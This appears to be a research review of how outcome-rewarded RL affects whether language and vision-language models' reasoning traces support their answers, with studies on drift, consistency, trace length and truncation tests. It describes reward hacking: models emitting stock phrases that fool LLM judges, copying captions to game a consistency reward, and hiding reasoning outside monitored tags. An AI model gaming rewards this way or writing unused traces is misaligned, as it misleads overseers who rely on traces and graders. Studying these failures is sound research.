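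ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with GRPO from the same starting point. It took 24% more GPU time. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose 4.8 points, against 1.5 on TempCompass and 0.3 on VideoMME. Huang and colleagues also compared bonus settings by their MMVU scores, which probably inflates the MMVU gain, although every setting they reported beat plain GRPO on that benchmark.

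The gain in the judge's consistency rate is better evidence for ACRE than the gain on shuffled options, because ACRE trains directly on shuffling and does not use the judge in training. But the judge's rate was only 2.3 points higher than for the SFT model on MathVista and 0.5 points higher on MMVU. Even after training on shuffled options, the model changed its choice on a quarter of the MMVU questions.

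### The right box with the wrong object

Correct answers that contradict their reasoning are easier to isolate when the answer is a location in an image. In visual intention grounding, the model reads a request, works out which object would satisfy it and draws a box around that object. For example, if the user wants something to hold soapy water while rinsing dishes, the target might be a bucket. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) call it "thinking drift" when a correct box follows reasoning about a different object.

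A 3-billion-parameter model was trained following the UniVG-R1 recipe, first with supervised fine-tuning on traces from a larger model and then with 500 steps of GRPO that rewarded box overlap (IoU) and format. It was tested before and after GRPO on the same 10,000 items. A response counted as drifted if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box but its object label was wrong.

GRPO corrected 539 boxes, and 85 of these (15.8%) had the wrong label. That is 2.4 times the rate among boxes that were correct before GRPO (6.54%). This comparison overstates the change because the earlier rate covers every box the model had right, including the easy ones, while the newly corrected boxes are ones it had recently got wrong. Labels on harder items would probably be less reliable whatever the training.

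A fairer comparison uses all correct boxed answers, both before and after GRPO. Among these, the rate of wrong labels rose from 6.54% to 7.94%. As a share of all responses, drift rose from 4.01% to 4.98%, a net increase of about one response in a hundred. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since 229 items drifted only after GRPO and 132 only before it (p = 3.7 × 10⁻⁷).

Of the 229 items that drifted only after GRPO, 144 had both the right box and the right label beforehand, and only the label became wrong. The other 85 had a wrong box before GRPO and a right one after. IoU does not depend on the label, so the reward did nothing to keep the label correct.

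Sun and colleagues use the label, which is part of the answer, as a stand-in for the object that the reasoning is about. They did not judge the text of the trace. The prompt does not ask for a label, and the model adds one out of habit from SFT. A model could name the bucket correctly in its trace and then mislabel it in its answer, or do the reverse. The measurement shows that one unrewarded part of the output became less accurate while the rewarded part improved, and the trace is also unrewarded. To counter drift, Sun and colleagues reward traces that make the reference answer more probable.

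### Consistency over the course of training

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, followed a vision-language model through training instead of comparing two points. They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the trace and the final answer, and make no claim about the model's internal process.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for format. A second run added 2,100 geometry problems. A third also altered 40% of the spatial and counting prompts by adding a caption, or the opening words of a trace, that was sometimes true and sometimes false. At intervals they tested the model on five spatial reasoning benchmarks and used Qwen3-32B to judge whether each trace agreed with its answer.

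Accuracy rose during training, while consistency generally fell, even on unaltered questions. Neither the geometry problems nor the altered prompts prevented the decline. Zhao and colleagues report the decline as curves and warn that results varied strikingly between random seeds, sometimes more than between choices of training data. The general decline is therefore better supported than any ranking of the three runs.

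Their judging is the most thoroughly checked in this group of studies. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B repeated the judgements on the responses of several open models, and all three judges agreed on 89% to 94% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.88. The judges only had to compare the trace's conclusion with the answer, which is much easier than deciding whether the reasoning is sound. Their instructions count a missing answer as inconsistent and an empty trace as consistent, so a model that always answered without reasoning would get a perfect score.

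Zhao and colleagues also tested five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They began each model's trace with a false statement, such as that a cat is to the left of a sofa, and let the model continue. The models often gave the right answer after a trace that pointed to the wrong one. The models that kept their accuracy best also had the least consistency between trace and answer, even on questions without a false opening.

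Inconsistency in this test is partly a sign that a model resists bad reasoning. A model can correct the false opening in its trace, which keeps the trace and answer consistent, or it can leave the opening uncorrected and still answer from the image, which makes them inconsistent. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker often followed the opening to a wrong answer that was consistent with the trace.

The models' earlier confidence supports the same conclusion. The probability SpaceR gave to the right option on the untouched question strongly predicted whether it would stay right after a false opening, with a score of 0.945 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. VLAA-Thinker's score was 0.611. SpaceR's answers evidently rested more on what it had already taken from the image and less on the text in front of it.

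Closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much more consistent. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem comes from current open training recipes, not from the tasks. The comparison is uneven because the researchers could insert a false opening into an open model's trace but could only instruct a closed model to start from one. These closed models also reason privately before they reply, so the tagged reasoning in the reply may be a write-up of a conclusion they had already reached.

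As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a right answer only if Qwen3 judged the trace consistent with it. This kept accuracy and consistency from diverging during training, and on unaltered questions it generally raised the share of responses that were both right and consistent. But the trained models relied too much on misleading text.

Combining the consistency reward with the altered prompts made training unstable. When a caption was true, the model could earn the full reward by copying it into the trace and the answer without using the image. In one test, a false caption named celery sticks as the item between the hummus and the chocolates. The model trained with both measures copied the caption as its entire trace and answered celery sticks, so its trace and answer were consistent but wrong. A model trained on altered prompts without the consistency reward wrote its own description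 of the scene and correctly answered carrot sticks.

### Search agents and open-book questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images and video, where the model can look at the picture again while it writes its answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied text questions using search agents, which are models that alternate between reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results before giving a short answer. They tested whether the last block of reasoning supports that answer in three families of agents trained with outcome reward.

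One score, string match, checks whether the answer's text appears in the last block. The other, entailment, uses a model trained to recognise whether one text implies another. The table gives results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Agent | Right answers, Natural Questions | String match / entailment, Natural Questions | String match / entailment, HotpotQA |
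|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 48.0% | 80.8% / 58.3% | 77.4% / 46.1% |
| Search-R1, 7B, with format reward | 48.8% | 3.2% / 1.5% | 12.2% / 2.2% |
| ReSearch, 7B | 39.6% | 87.7% / 83.6% | 91.2% / 81.3% |
| DeSA, 7B | 46.8% | 57.5% / 42.7% | 48.5% / 37.8% |
| DeSA, 3B | 37.5% | 45.2% / 72.6% | 68.8% / 76.4% |

In these results, accuracy doesn't reliably indicate whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. ReSearch's answers are far better supported than the 7B DeSA's, but fewer of them are correct. The support scores also depend heavily on how support is measured. For the 3B DeSA on Natural Questions, string match and entailment agreed on only 46.4% of responses. Zhou and colleagues read cases where the two disagreed and found that the entailment model often rejected short answers that did follow from the reasoning, so they adopted string match. But string match only checks whether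 the trace mentions the answer, so a trace that considers the final answer and rejects it still passes.

The Search-R1 variant with a format reward had near-zero scores because it tended to keep searching until it ran out of permitted turns and then had to answer at once. Its last block of reasoning contained a plan for the next search and no conclusion. These answers lack support in the trace but do not contradict it, and they were slightly more accurate than those of the agent without the format reward. All of these scores come from agents that had already been trained, so they show how much support outcome-trained agents give their answers but not whether the training reduced that support.

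Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with two small extra rewards, a method they call VERITAS. One, weighted 0.05, depends on whether the reasoning uses the documents just retrieved, as scored by a smaller model trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements. The other, weighted 0.02, is string match. Averaged over seven question sets, string match rose from 80.8% to 87.0% and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.5%.

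The reward for using documents achieved nearly all of this alone, with string match at 86.9% and accuracy at 44.7%. This is encouraging because an agent could satisfy the string-match reward simply by writing its answer into the last block. With both rewards, string match rose from 64.4% to 86.7% on 2Wiki, a set of multi-step questions, but fell from 89.8% to 83.8% on the simpler TriviaQA. Using the document reward from the start of training made the reasoning fit the documents better but lowered accuracy, so the team phased the rewards in after the first pass through the data.

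*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used open-book questions, which come with a passage that contains the answer. The researchers compared both the trace and the answer with the passage instead of with each other, and mainly tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On questions about news articles, a judge found that the passage supported 67.4% of the model's answers, but supported every sentence in only 6% of its traces. During GRPO with an answer-only reward, the share of supported answers rose and the share of fully supported traces fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that the reward reinforced unsupported steps that came before right answers.

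A trace passes only if every sentence in it is supported, so longer traces fail more often even if their sentences are no worse. If each sentence of a 50-sentence trace had a 95% chance of passing, only 8% of traces would pass. Length could therefore account for part of the decline.

The improvement in answers also comes from only this one model. Across five question sets, GRPO raised its share of supported answers from 66.2% to 77.3%, but its accuracy fell from 44.9 to 38.7 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The share of supported answers fell for two Qwen3 models, from 90.1% to 81.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version and from 81.3% to 80.0% for the smaller one. Because the training was meant to raise accuracy, a run that lowered it is weak evidence about the effects of outcome reward when it works as intended.

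Other figures from Nie and colleagues fit the logic prior, since right answers tended to follow better-grounded reasoning. In the distilled model's traces, 21.0% of sentences were unsupported when the answer was right and 40.6% when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen3 model, the figures were 8.3% and 19.7%. But the theorem requires sound traces to do better on the same question. These figures compare traces across questions, and hard questions could produce both more unsupported sentences and more wrong answers.

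Nie and colleagues tested whether the unsupported sentences matter by having GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them, using cases where the original answer was right. The distilled model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions and the larger Qwen3 model to 48.8%. The researchers kept the most damaging of five candidate questions in each case, which raised these rates, and a question built on a false statement may mislead a model that had not misread the passage. Their method, FaithRL, rewards individual sentences and restarts flawed traces from the last supported one. It cut the share of unsupported sentences before right answers from 21.0% to 7.5% in the distilled model.

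### Why a consistent trace may still be unused

A judge that checks consistency only compares the trace with the answer, so it cannot detect whether the answer depended on the trace. A model that identifies the right option as soon as it processes the image can still write a paragraph that leads up to that option, much as the model in the 25 × 4 example writes out steps for a product it could give without them.

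Another of Zhao and colleagues' tests suggests that such cases are common in simple visual tasks. They replaced the reasoning of the five open models with a stock sentence announcing the final answer. Accuracy moved by less than 2.3 points in 23 of the 25 pairs of model and benchmark, and rose by 5.2 and 6.2 points in the other two. The models did become less certain of their answers, so the written reasoning had some effect on their confidence even where it barely affected accuracy. The test is evidence of whether the models needed the reasoning, and they may have used it even if they didn't need it.

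An inconsistent response is more informative. If the trace points to B and the model answers C, the trace's conclusion did not determine the answer, although earlier parts may have influenced it. A consistency rate of 81.3% therefore means that, apart from errors by the judge, at most 81.3% of the answers followed from their traces' conclusions, and the true share could be far lower.

This also limits what a reward for consistency can achieve. A model can get the reward by deriving its answer from its trace, or by choosing an answer some other way and writing a trace to match. The trace affects the answer only in the first case, but a judge that reads the finished response rewards both equally. ACRE comes closer to a causal test, because the model has to answer a changed question from an existing trace. But the video is still available for the second answer, so a model can get the full bonus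 by answering from the video alone.

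## Traces that shrink, go empty or run past the answer

After outcome-only training, some models write almost nothing before they answer, which leaves a judge little or no trace to compare with the answer. Others write thousands of tokens more than they did before training, and often continue after reaching the answer.

A trace can be short for three unrelated reasons. The model may have learned to write little, in which case it normally still gives an answer and can earn the full reward. A token limit may have stopped the response partway, which usually leaves it with no answer and a score of 0. Or an experimenter may have cut a finished trace to see whether the answer changes, which is a test of a trained model and not an effect of training.

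### Models that learn to write little

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with GRPO on 272,600 questions about images, including charts, documents and everyday scenes. The questions came without worked solutions, and the reward covered only correctness and format. The trained model tended to write short traces with no reasoning. One question was how many shipments in a stem-and-leaf plot had exactly 56 boxes. The trace was a single sentence about needing to look for 56 in the plot, much like the vague plans that Yu and colleagues found in traces on matrix tasks. The model answered 1, but the plot contains no 56.

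Training raised accuracy slightly on three benchmarks, from 61.5% to 61.8% on MathVista, from 19.1% to 20.3% on MathVision (a set of harder visual mathematics) and from 52.4% to 54.3% on the general benchmark MMStar. It lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 78.6% on another general benchmark, MMBench. Xia and colleagues think that many training questions were easy enough to answer without working, so the model learned to skip the working, and this failed on harder ones.

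Their remedy makes the model describe the image before reasoning, and adds a reward if a language model can answer the question from the description alone. Traces became longer, and accuracy rose to 69.4% on MathVista and 66.5% on MMStar. Xia and colleagues link the higher accuracy to the longer traces. But the remedy also put much more information from the image into the text, which could have raised accuracy even without longer reasoning.

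In one variant, which combined this extra reward with a weak penalty on drift from the original model, the model left the reasoning block empty and put a short chain of reasoning in the space for the description instead. Counting tokens between the reasoning tags would miss that text.

Reasoning can also move into the visible reply. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports on three models trained in a mode that omits the separate trace. The original version of each model scored how closely responses resembled its own thinking text. By this score, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses after training were closer to thinking text than its earlier ones in 94% of pairwise comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The figures for the two smaller models were 86% and 84%. The 8-billion-parameter model's internal activations had also moved 56% of the way from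 its no-thinking mode to its thinking mode.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not?*, tried to make models skip reasoning when they don't need it. During SFT, they replaced a random half of the traces with empty ones, a step they call thought dropout. They then ran GRPO with rewards for correctness and format, and the format check accepted an empty trace. The table compares this method with plain GRPO. In CLEVR, the model counts simple objects in an image, and GeoQA consists of school geometry problems.

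| Model and task | Before training | After plain GRPO | After thought dropout and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, CLEVR | 306 tokens, 64.0% right | 227 tokens, 93.5% right | 28 tokens, 98.5% right |
| 3B, GeoQA | 924 tokens, 36% right | 272 tokens, 37% right | 96 tokens, 51% right |
| 7B, GeoQA | 939 tokens, 38% right | 1,069 tokens, 44% right | 112 tokens, 61% right |

Plain GRPO cut the 3B model's geometry responses by about 70% and lengthened the 7B model's by 14%, although the two models' responses started at almost the same length. After thought dropout, the share of empty traces grew during GRPO as the reward rose. When the model did write a trace, it was about as long as one from plain GRPO, so the reduction in length came from skipping traces.

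The geometry accuracies are weak evidence that skipping is harmless, because Wang and colleagues tested the models on the problems they had trained on. The SFT examples included the correct answers, half of them straight after an empty trace, so the model may have memorised some. In one example it correctly gave an angle of 27 degrees with no working, while the plain GRPO model wrote a long derivation and wrongly answered 54.

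The counting results are more convincing because they come from 200 unseen questions. On Super-CLEVR, a harder set that neither model had trained on, the model trained with thought dropout scored 62.8%, against 51.9% with plain GRPO and 57.3% before training. In phone navigation, the 3B model used 922 tokens per task instead of 3,664 and chose exactly the right action just as often (59% of the time).

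Some training recipes remove the trace on purpose. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning without explicit thinking can beat the version with it at image classification, especially in smaller models. Its prompt tells the model not to think, and its training drops the format reward and rewards only outputs that exactly match the reference answer. This reward still depends only on the outcome, but it discourages any text beyond the label.

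A model also gains little by writing out steps it has already worked through. *Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) has the model respond to each question with a quick answer, a check, a slower second attempt and a summary. The summary has to reach the same answer as the second attempt, which is already in the conversation. Summaries sometimes shrank to a very short answer, so the method gives no reward to those below a threshold of, for example, 300 tokens.

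The summary's reward included both the outcome and the log-probability of the summary given the original quick-answer prompt. The log-probability term was meant to discourage bare answers, which the model would be unlikely to produce directly. But the formula sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so extra length lowers the reward. A bare answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contributes −6.9, while a 300-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 contributes −31.6. If Chung and colleagues applied the formula as written, this term may have encouraged the collapse.

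### Empty responses that a judge accepts

When a language model does the scoring, a response may be rewarded without containing an answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the question and the reference answer. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases that usually introduce a worked solution, and the judge consistently marked these phrases as correct.

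They then tested a range of judges with ten responses that contained no solution, including a blank, single punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. On questions from many subjects, the judge from the collapsed run accepted these responses 51.4% of the time on average, and one of the phrases 70.5% of the time. Llama-3-70B accepted them 66.2% of the time and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 stayed below 1% on average.

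Judges trained for the task were not always safer. The small judge from *General-Reasoner* accepted a blank response to 66.8% of problems in the MATH benchmark. The judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* rejected nearly all empty responses on the many-subject questions, but on a second general benchmark it accepted one stock phrase about 11% of the time.

A judge like this changes v(z) in the trace term. If it accepts a stock phrase 70% of the time, the phrase earns more reward on average than real working on any question the model would get right less than 70% of the time. Training then favours the phrase, and accuracy measured by the same judge appears to rise.

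Zhao, Liu and colleagues fixed most of the problem by fine-tuning a judge on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. The new judge accepted almost none of the empty responses. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped substantially, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Extracting the answer before judging is not enough, because many judges accept a blank, so the program also has to give 0 whenever it finds no answer.

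### Longer traces on hard problems

Outcome-only training often makes traces longer when the questions are hard and the checker is reliable. Beliaev argues that each restart or change of approach gives the model another chance at the answer, and the reward does not penalise the extra text. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the model recognises a right answer when it finds one, it succeeds 27% of the time with three attempts and 41% with five. Extra attempts help much less if the model cannot recognise a right answer.

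In Beliaev's experiments on hard mathematics, GRPO increased the average trace length from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Beliaev sees this as more reasoning of the same quality.

Other results suggest that much of the extra text is unnecessary. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a version that multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as a response gets longer relative to the others in its group. On the 2024 AIME, the GRPO model used 12,885 tokens per problem and scored 41.0, while the length-aware model used 8,760 and scored 44.0. On the easier MATH-500, the length-aware model used 2,405 tokens instead of 5,788 and scored 88.7 instead of 87.2.

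### Text after the answer

Some of the growth comes after the trace has reached the right answer. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, trained the base model Qwen3-4B with GRPO, rewarding only correctness and format. They scanned each trace sentence by sentence for the first point where a program could extract the right answer. As accuracy rose during training, words associated with checking became more common before and after that point.

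Text after the answer gets the same advantage as the steps that found it. In the train example, a sound rollout that reached 145 and then recalculated it twice would get an advantage of +0.58 for the whole response, including the recalculations. Chung and colleagues give the same explanation for dead ends before the answer, which also get credit if the rollout succeeds.

Right rollouts have a positive advantage, but wrong rollouts contain checks too, so training reinforces this text only if it is more common in the right ones. Suppose that four of eight rollouts are right, with an advantage of +1 each, and the other four have −1 each. If three right rollouts and two wrong ones end by rechecking their answer, the net push towards rechecking is +1, but if two of each do so, the pushes cancel out. Wei and colleagues found that, early in training, successful rollouts repeated their final answers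 slightly more often than unsuccessful ones for the same question. They argue that training amplifies this difference.

Some of this checking may deserve its credit. Unlike the researchers' program, the model doesn't have the reference answer, so it has no sure way to tell that its answer is right when it first appears. A check that looks redundant in hindsight may come from the same behavior that catches errors on other questions. A model may also repeat an answer more often when its confidence is already high, in which case the repetition would go along with correct answers without causing them. Wei and colleagues do not assume that all text after the answer is redundant.

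The method takes a successful rollout, adds a copy that stops soon after the answer to the group, and ranks the copy above the original. The original's lower score could also penalize the useful steps that both rollouts share, so the method leaves those steps out of the original's update. This shortened traces on mathematics, science questions and code, mainly after the answer, while preserving accuracy.

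### Responses cut off by a token limit

Longer traces run into token limits more often. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with a simpler method on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The simpler method samples many responses from the untrained model and fine-tunes it on the correct ones. The tasks were to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and then report one result, such as a count or a median. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with no format term, and any response that reached 4,352 tokens scored 0.

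On 300 test problems, 1.3% to 10.3% of the GRPO models' responses hit the limit, depending on the training questions and the random seed. The figure was 4.3% before training and at most 3.3% for the simpler method. On 200 harder problems, with wider ranges and more steps, 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' responses hit it, compared with 13% before training.

GRPO still scored 8 to 11 points higher in test accuracy. It would lead by at least 6 points even if every cut-off response from the simpler method counted as right and every one from GRPO as wrong. On the harder problems, the length limit hid much of GRPO's advantage. With one set of training questions, its lead on those problems was 3.0 points under the original limit and 11.5 when Chaudhry doubled the limit for testing. Even then, 11% to 31% of the GRPO models' responses were cut off.

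Cut-offs can also lower consistency scores, because some judges, including those Zhao, Shah and colleagues used, mark a response without an answer as inconsistent.

### What decides whether traces grow or shrink

The trace term gives a simple rule for the direction. Write ℓ(z) for the length of trace z. If training changes the probability of each trace in proportion to π(z | x) · (v(z) − J), the average length changes in proportion to

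Σ π(z | x) · (v(z) − J) · ℓ(z) = Cov(ℓ, v)

Whether the average trace grows or shrinks depends on the covariance between length and success among traces for the same question. The average length grows if longer traces are right more often, and shrinks if shorter traces are. If length makes no difference to success, the reward doesn't consistently change it in either direction. This rule is a simplification because it treats traces as separate options, while an update to a real model's weights changes the probabilities of many traces at once.

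Difficulty affects the covariance because extra working usually helps more on hard questions. Chaudhry's results fit this. GRPO models trained only on easy questions hit the limit on 26% of the harder problems, on average, and models trained on a mix of difficulties hit it on 48%. Li and colleagues also tested a method that imposed a limit of about 4,000 tokens during training. It shortened the average response on MATH-500 by three quarters and lowered the score there by only 0.7 points, but it lowered the AIME score by 8.5 points.

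Two of Chaudhry's control runs suggest that the growth comes from rewarding right answers, not from the training procedure itself. Each used the same questions and recipe as one of the mixed-difficulty runs but a different reward. On the harder problems, 46.5% of responses hit the limit with the correctness reward, compared with 7.5% with random rewards and 10.5% with a reward only for finishing with an explicit answer. Each control was a single run.

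Starting behaviour matters because GRPO can only reinforce lengths that the model already produces. Wang and colleagues first tried a prompt that let the model leave its trace empty on simple questions, but it did so only twice on geometry and never on phone navigation. They also tried a bonus of 1 for an empty trace, but no response earned it in the first 100 steps. GRPO made skipping more common only after SFT had introduced it. Starting length alone doesn't determine whether responses grow or shrink. On geometry, the 7B model gained 6 points of accuracy as its responses grew, while the 3B model gained 1 point as its responses shrank. Longer working may have been more useful to the larger model.

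A penalty on tokens can make traces shrink when they would otherwise grow. Suppose that half of a model's traces have 200 tokens and are right 30% of the time, while the other half have 1,000 tokens and are right 50% of the time. If only the answer is rewarded, the average length grows. If there is also a penalty per token of more than 0.00025 of the reward for a right answer, the penalty on the 800 extra tokens exceeds the 0.2 they add to the expected reward, and the average length shrinks.

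Under GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose four rollouts are all wrong, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and each token lowers the reward by 0.00001. The rewards are −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.04. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their small standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The shortest wrong answer therefore gets more than twice the advantage of the sound rollout in the train example. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty from the reward led to rapid shortening and lower task rewards at every strength they tried. Their method multiplies the reward instead, so a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. Rewards meant to make the answer depend on the trace can also shorten traces.

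GRPO also changes each token's weight by dividing the loss by response length. Chaudhry's recipe normalised the loss over tokens instead of over each response, and traces still grew, so this weighting cannot be the only cause of longer traces.

A format reward favours responses that finish. Chaudhry's control run rewarded only finishing with an explicit answer. The share of test responses that hit the length limit fell from 4.3% to 1.0%, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%.

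## Cutting the trace short to see whether the answer changes

A truncation test helps show whether a model used its trace. An experimenter stops the trace partway, makes the model answer immediately, and compares that answer with the one it gave after the whole trace. If the answer is the same wherever the trace is cut, the model could have given it without the rest of the trace.

### Early answering

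Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed this test, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained on human preferences, not on checked answers. They prompted it to think step by step so that it would write out its reasoning.

They used eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces for each question, with an average length of four sentences. The researchers cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, then asked the model for its single most likely answer. In one question, from a set of algebra word problems called AQuA, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of the whole population that has at least four. In its trace, the model multiplies the two figures to get 7.2% and names option D.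 If the trace is cut before the multiplication, the model has to find the product without writing it down, or guess among five options. After the multiplication, it only has to match 7.2% to a letter.

For each task, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model's answer from a shortened trace matched its final answer as they kept more of the trace, and measured the area above this curve. An area of 0 means that no cut changed the answer.

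| Task | Area above the curve | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
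| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on each of the three science sets. How often the trace changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, traces often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have made almost as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. On HellaSwag, they lowered accuracy. On both tasks, the trace affected the model's answers even though the model did about as well or better without it.

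Model size mattered too. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and on six tasks they changed their answers less often than the 13-billion model. On addition problems, the trace mattered less as the models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smallest models cannot yet use written reasoning and that the largest can often answer without it.

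### Measuring the change in probability

Early answering registers only whether the answer changed. A cut may leave the answer the same but make the model much less sure of it. Yu and colleagues therefore based their score, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), on probabilities. Suppose a model has answered question q with a trace of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, followed by the answer y. For each k from 1 to T, keep only the first k tokens of the trace, force the model to answer, and compute the probability that it gives y:

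p_k = P(y | q, t₁ … t_k)

The last value, p_T, is the probability of y after the whole trace. The calculation doesn't use the reference answer, so y may be right or wrong.

Each p_k describes a choice between two outcomes, y and anything else. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two such distributions lie apart. Write m for the average of p_k and p_T. Then

JS(p_k, p_T) = ½ · D(p_k, m) + ½ · D(p_T, m)

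where D(p, m) = p · ln(p / m) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − m))

The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and ln 2, about 0.69, when one is 0 and the other is 1. CIR is its average over all the prefixes:

CIR = (1 / T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Suppose an experimenter cuts two traces at ten evenly spaced points. Yu and colleagues also cut traces at ten evenly spaced points to save computation when they use CIR as a training reward.

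| Trace | Probability of the final answer | JS at each cut | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer known from the start | 0.93 at nine points, 0.95 at the end | 0.0009 at nine points, then 0 | 0.0008 |
| Answer found late | 0.10 at eight points, 0.95 at the last two | 0.43 at eight points, then 0 twice | 0.34 |

These figures use natural logarithms, though Yu and colleagues don't state the base in their formula. With base 2, every score would be 1.44 times as large, so the second trace would score 0.50, and a threshold such as 0.1 would correspond to a smaller change in probability.

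A CIR of almost exactly 0 means that the model was about as likely to give its final answer at every cut as at the end. A score a little below 0.1 is harder to interpret. A trace gets 0.09 if the answer's probability is 0.60 at nine points and 0.95 at the end, a substantial gain in confidence. It also gets 0.09 if the probability is 0.10 at the first two points and 0.95 at the other eight, which means the first part of the trace fully determined the answer.

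CIR can also be low because the answer stays improbable, as can happen with a long answer such as a grid of numbers, where every token has to match. If a trace raises the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the answer becomes fifty times as likely, but CIR is at most 0.016. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to write more faithful traces, instead measures how much the answer's log-probability drops when the experimenter removes a step and everything after it. On that scale, the rise from 0.001 to 0.05 scores 3.9 and the rise from 0.10 to 0.95 scores 2.3, so the two measures rank these traces in opposite orders.

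### Causal importance before and after outcome-only training

In work presented at ICML 2026, Yu and colleagues used CIR to test whether outcome-only training makes models depend more on their traces. They started with four instruction-following models that had not yet had RLVR: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. For each of 40 ReasoningGym tasks, they trained on 20,000 examples with GRPO, sampling eight rollouts per question and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

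They chose tasks that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong before training. They left out a task on time intervals, similar to the train example, because the model already scored 80% on it.

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. It fell on 19, but that count doesn't reflect the size of the falls, because a drop from 0.05 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.40 to 0.10. It rose on others, including the number puzzle countdown and a task on power functions.

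A model's initial CIR predicted its final CIR better than its gain in accuracy predicted its gain in CIR. The rank correlation between the two gains was 0.17, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

Yu and colleagues contrast two tasks. The first, in advanced geometry, includes questions about the orthocentre, the point where a triangle's three altitudes meet. After training, the model worked out slopes and line equations in its traces and then found where the lines cross. CIR rose, as one would expect if the final answer depended on these calculations. The second task gives the model a grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as mirroring the grid, removing a column or replacing every 8 with a 6. Accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to a restatement of the operations, with no intermediate grids. CIR fell, and Yu and colleagues infer that the model had learned a shortcut that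 bypassed the steps. Because the answer is itself a grid, the model may also have been able to do some of the work while writing it.

The geometry result is less certain than it looks, because an appendix reports that CIR on advanced geometry fell for the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to the appendix, the trace went from explaining what an altitude is to just saying to use the orthocentre formula. The rest of that appendix is about the other three models, so the model may be misnamed, but the paper does not resolve the conflict.

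The other three models also had low CIR on many tasks during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest scores and ended with low CIR on most tasks. Its CIR was also more strongly correlated with its performance (0.59) than the 7-billion model's was (0.22, not statistically significant).

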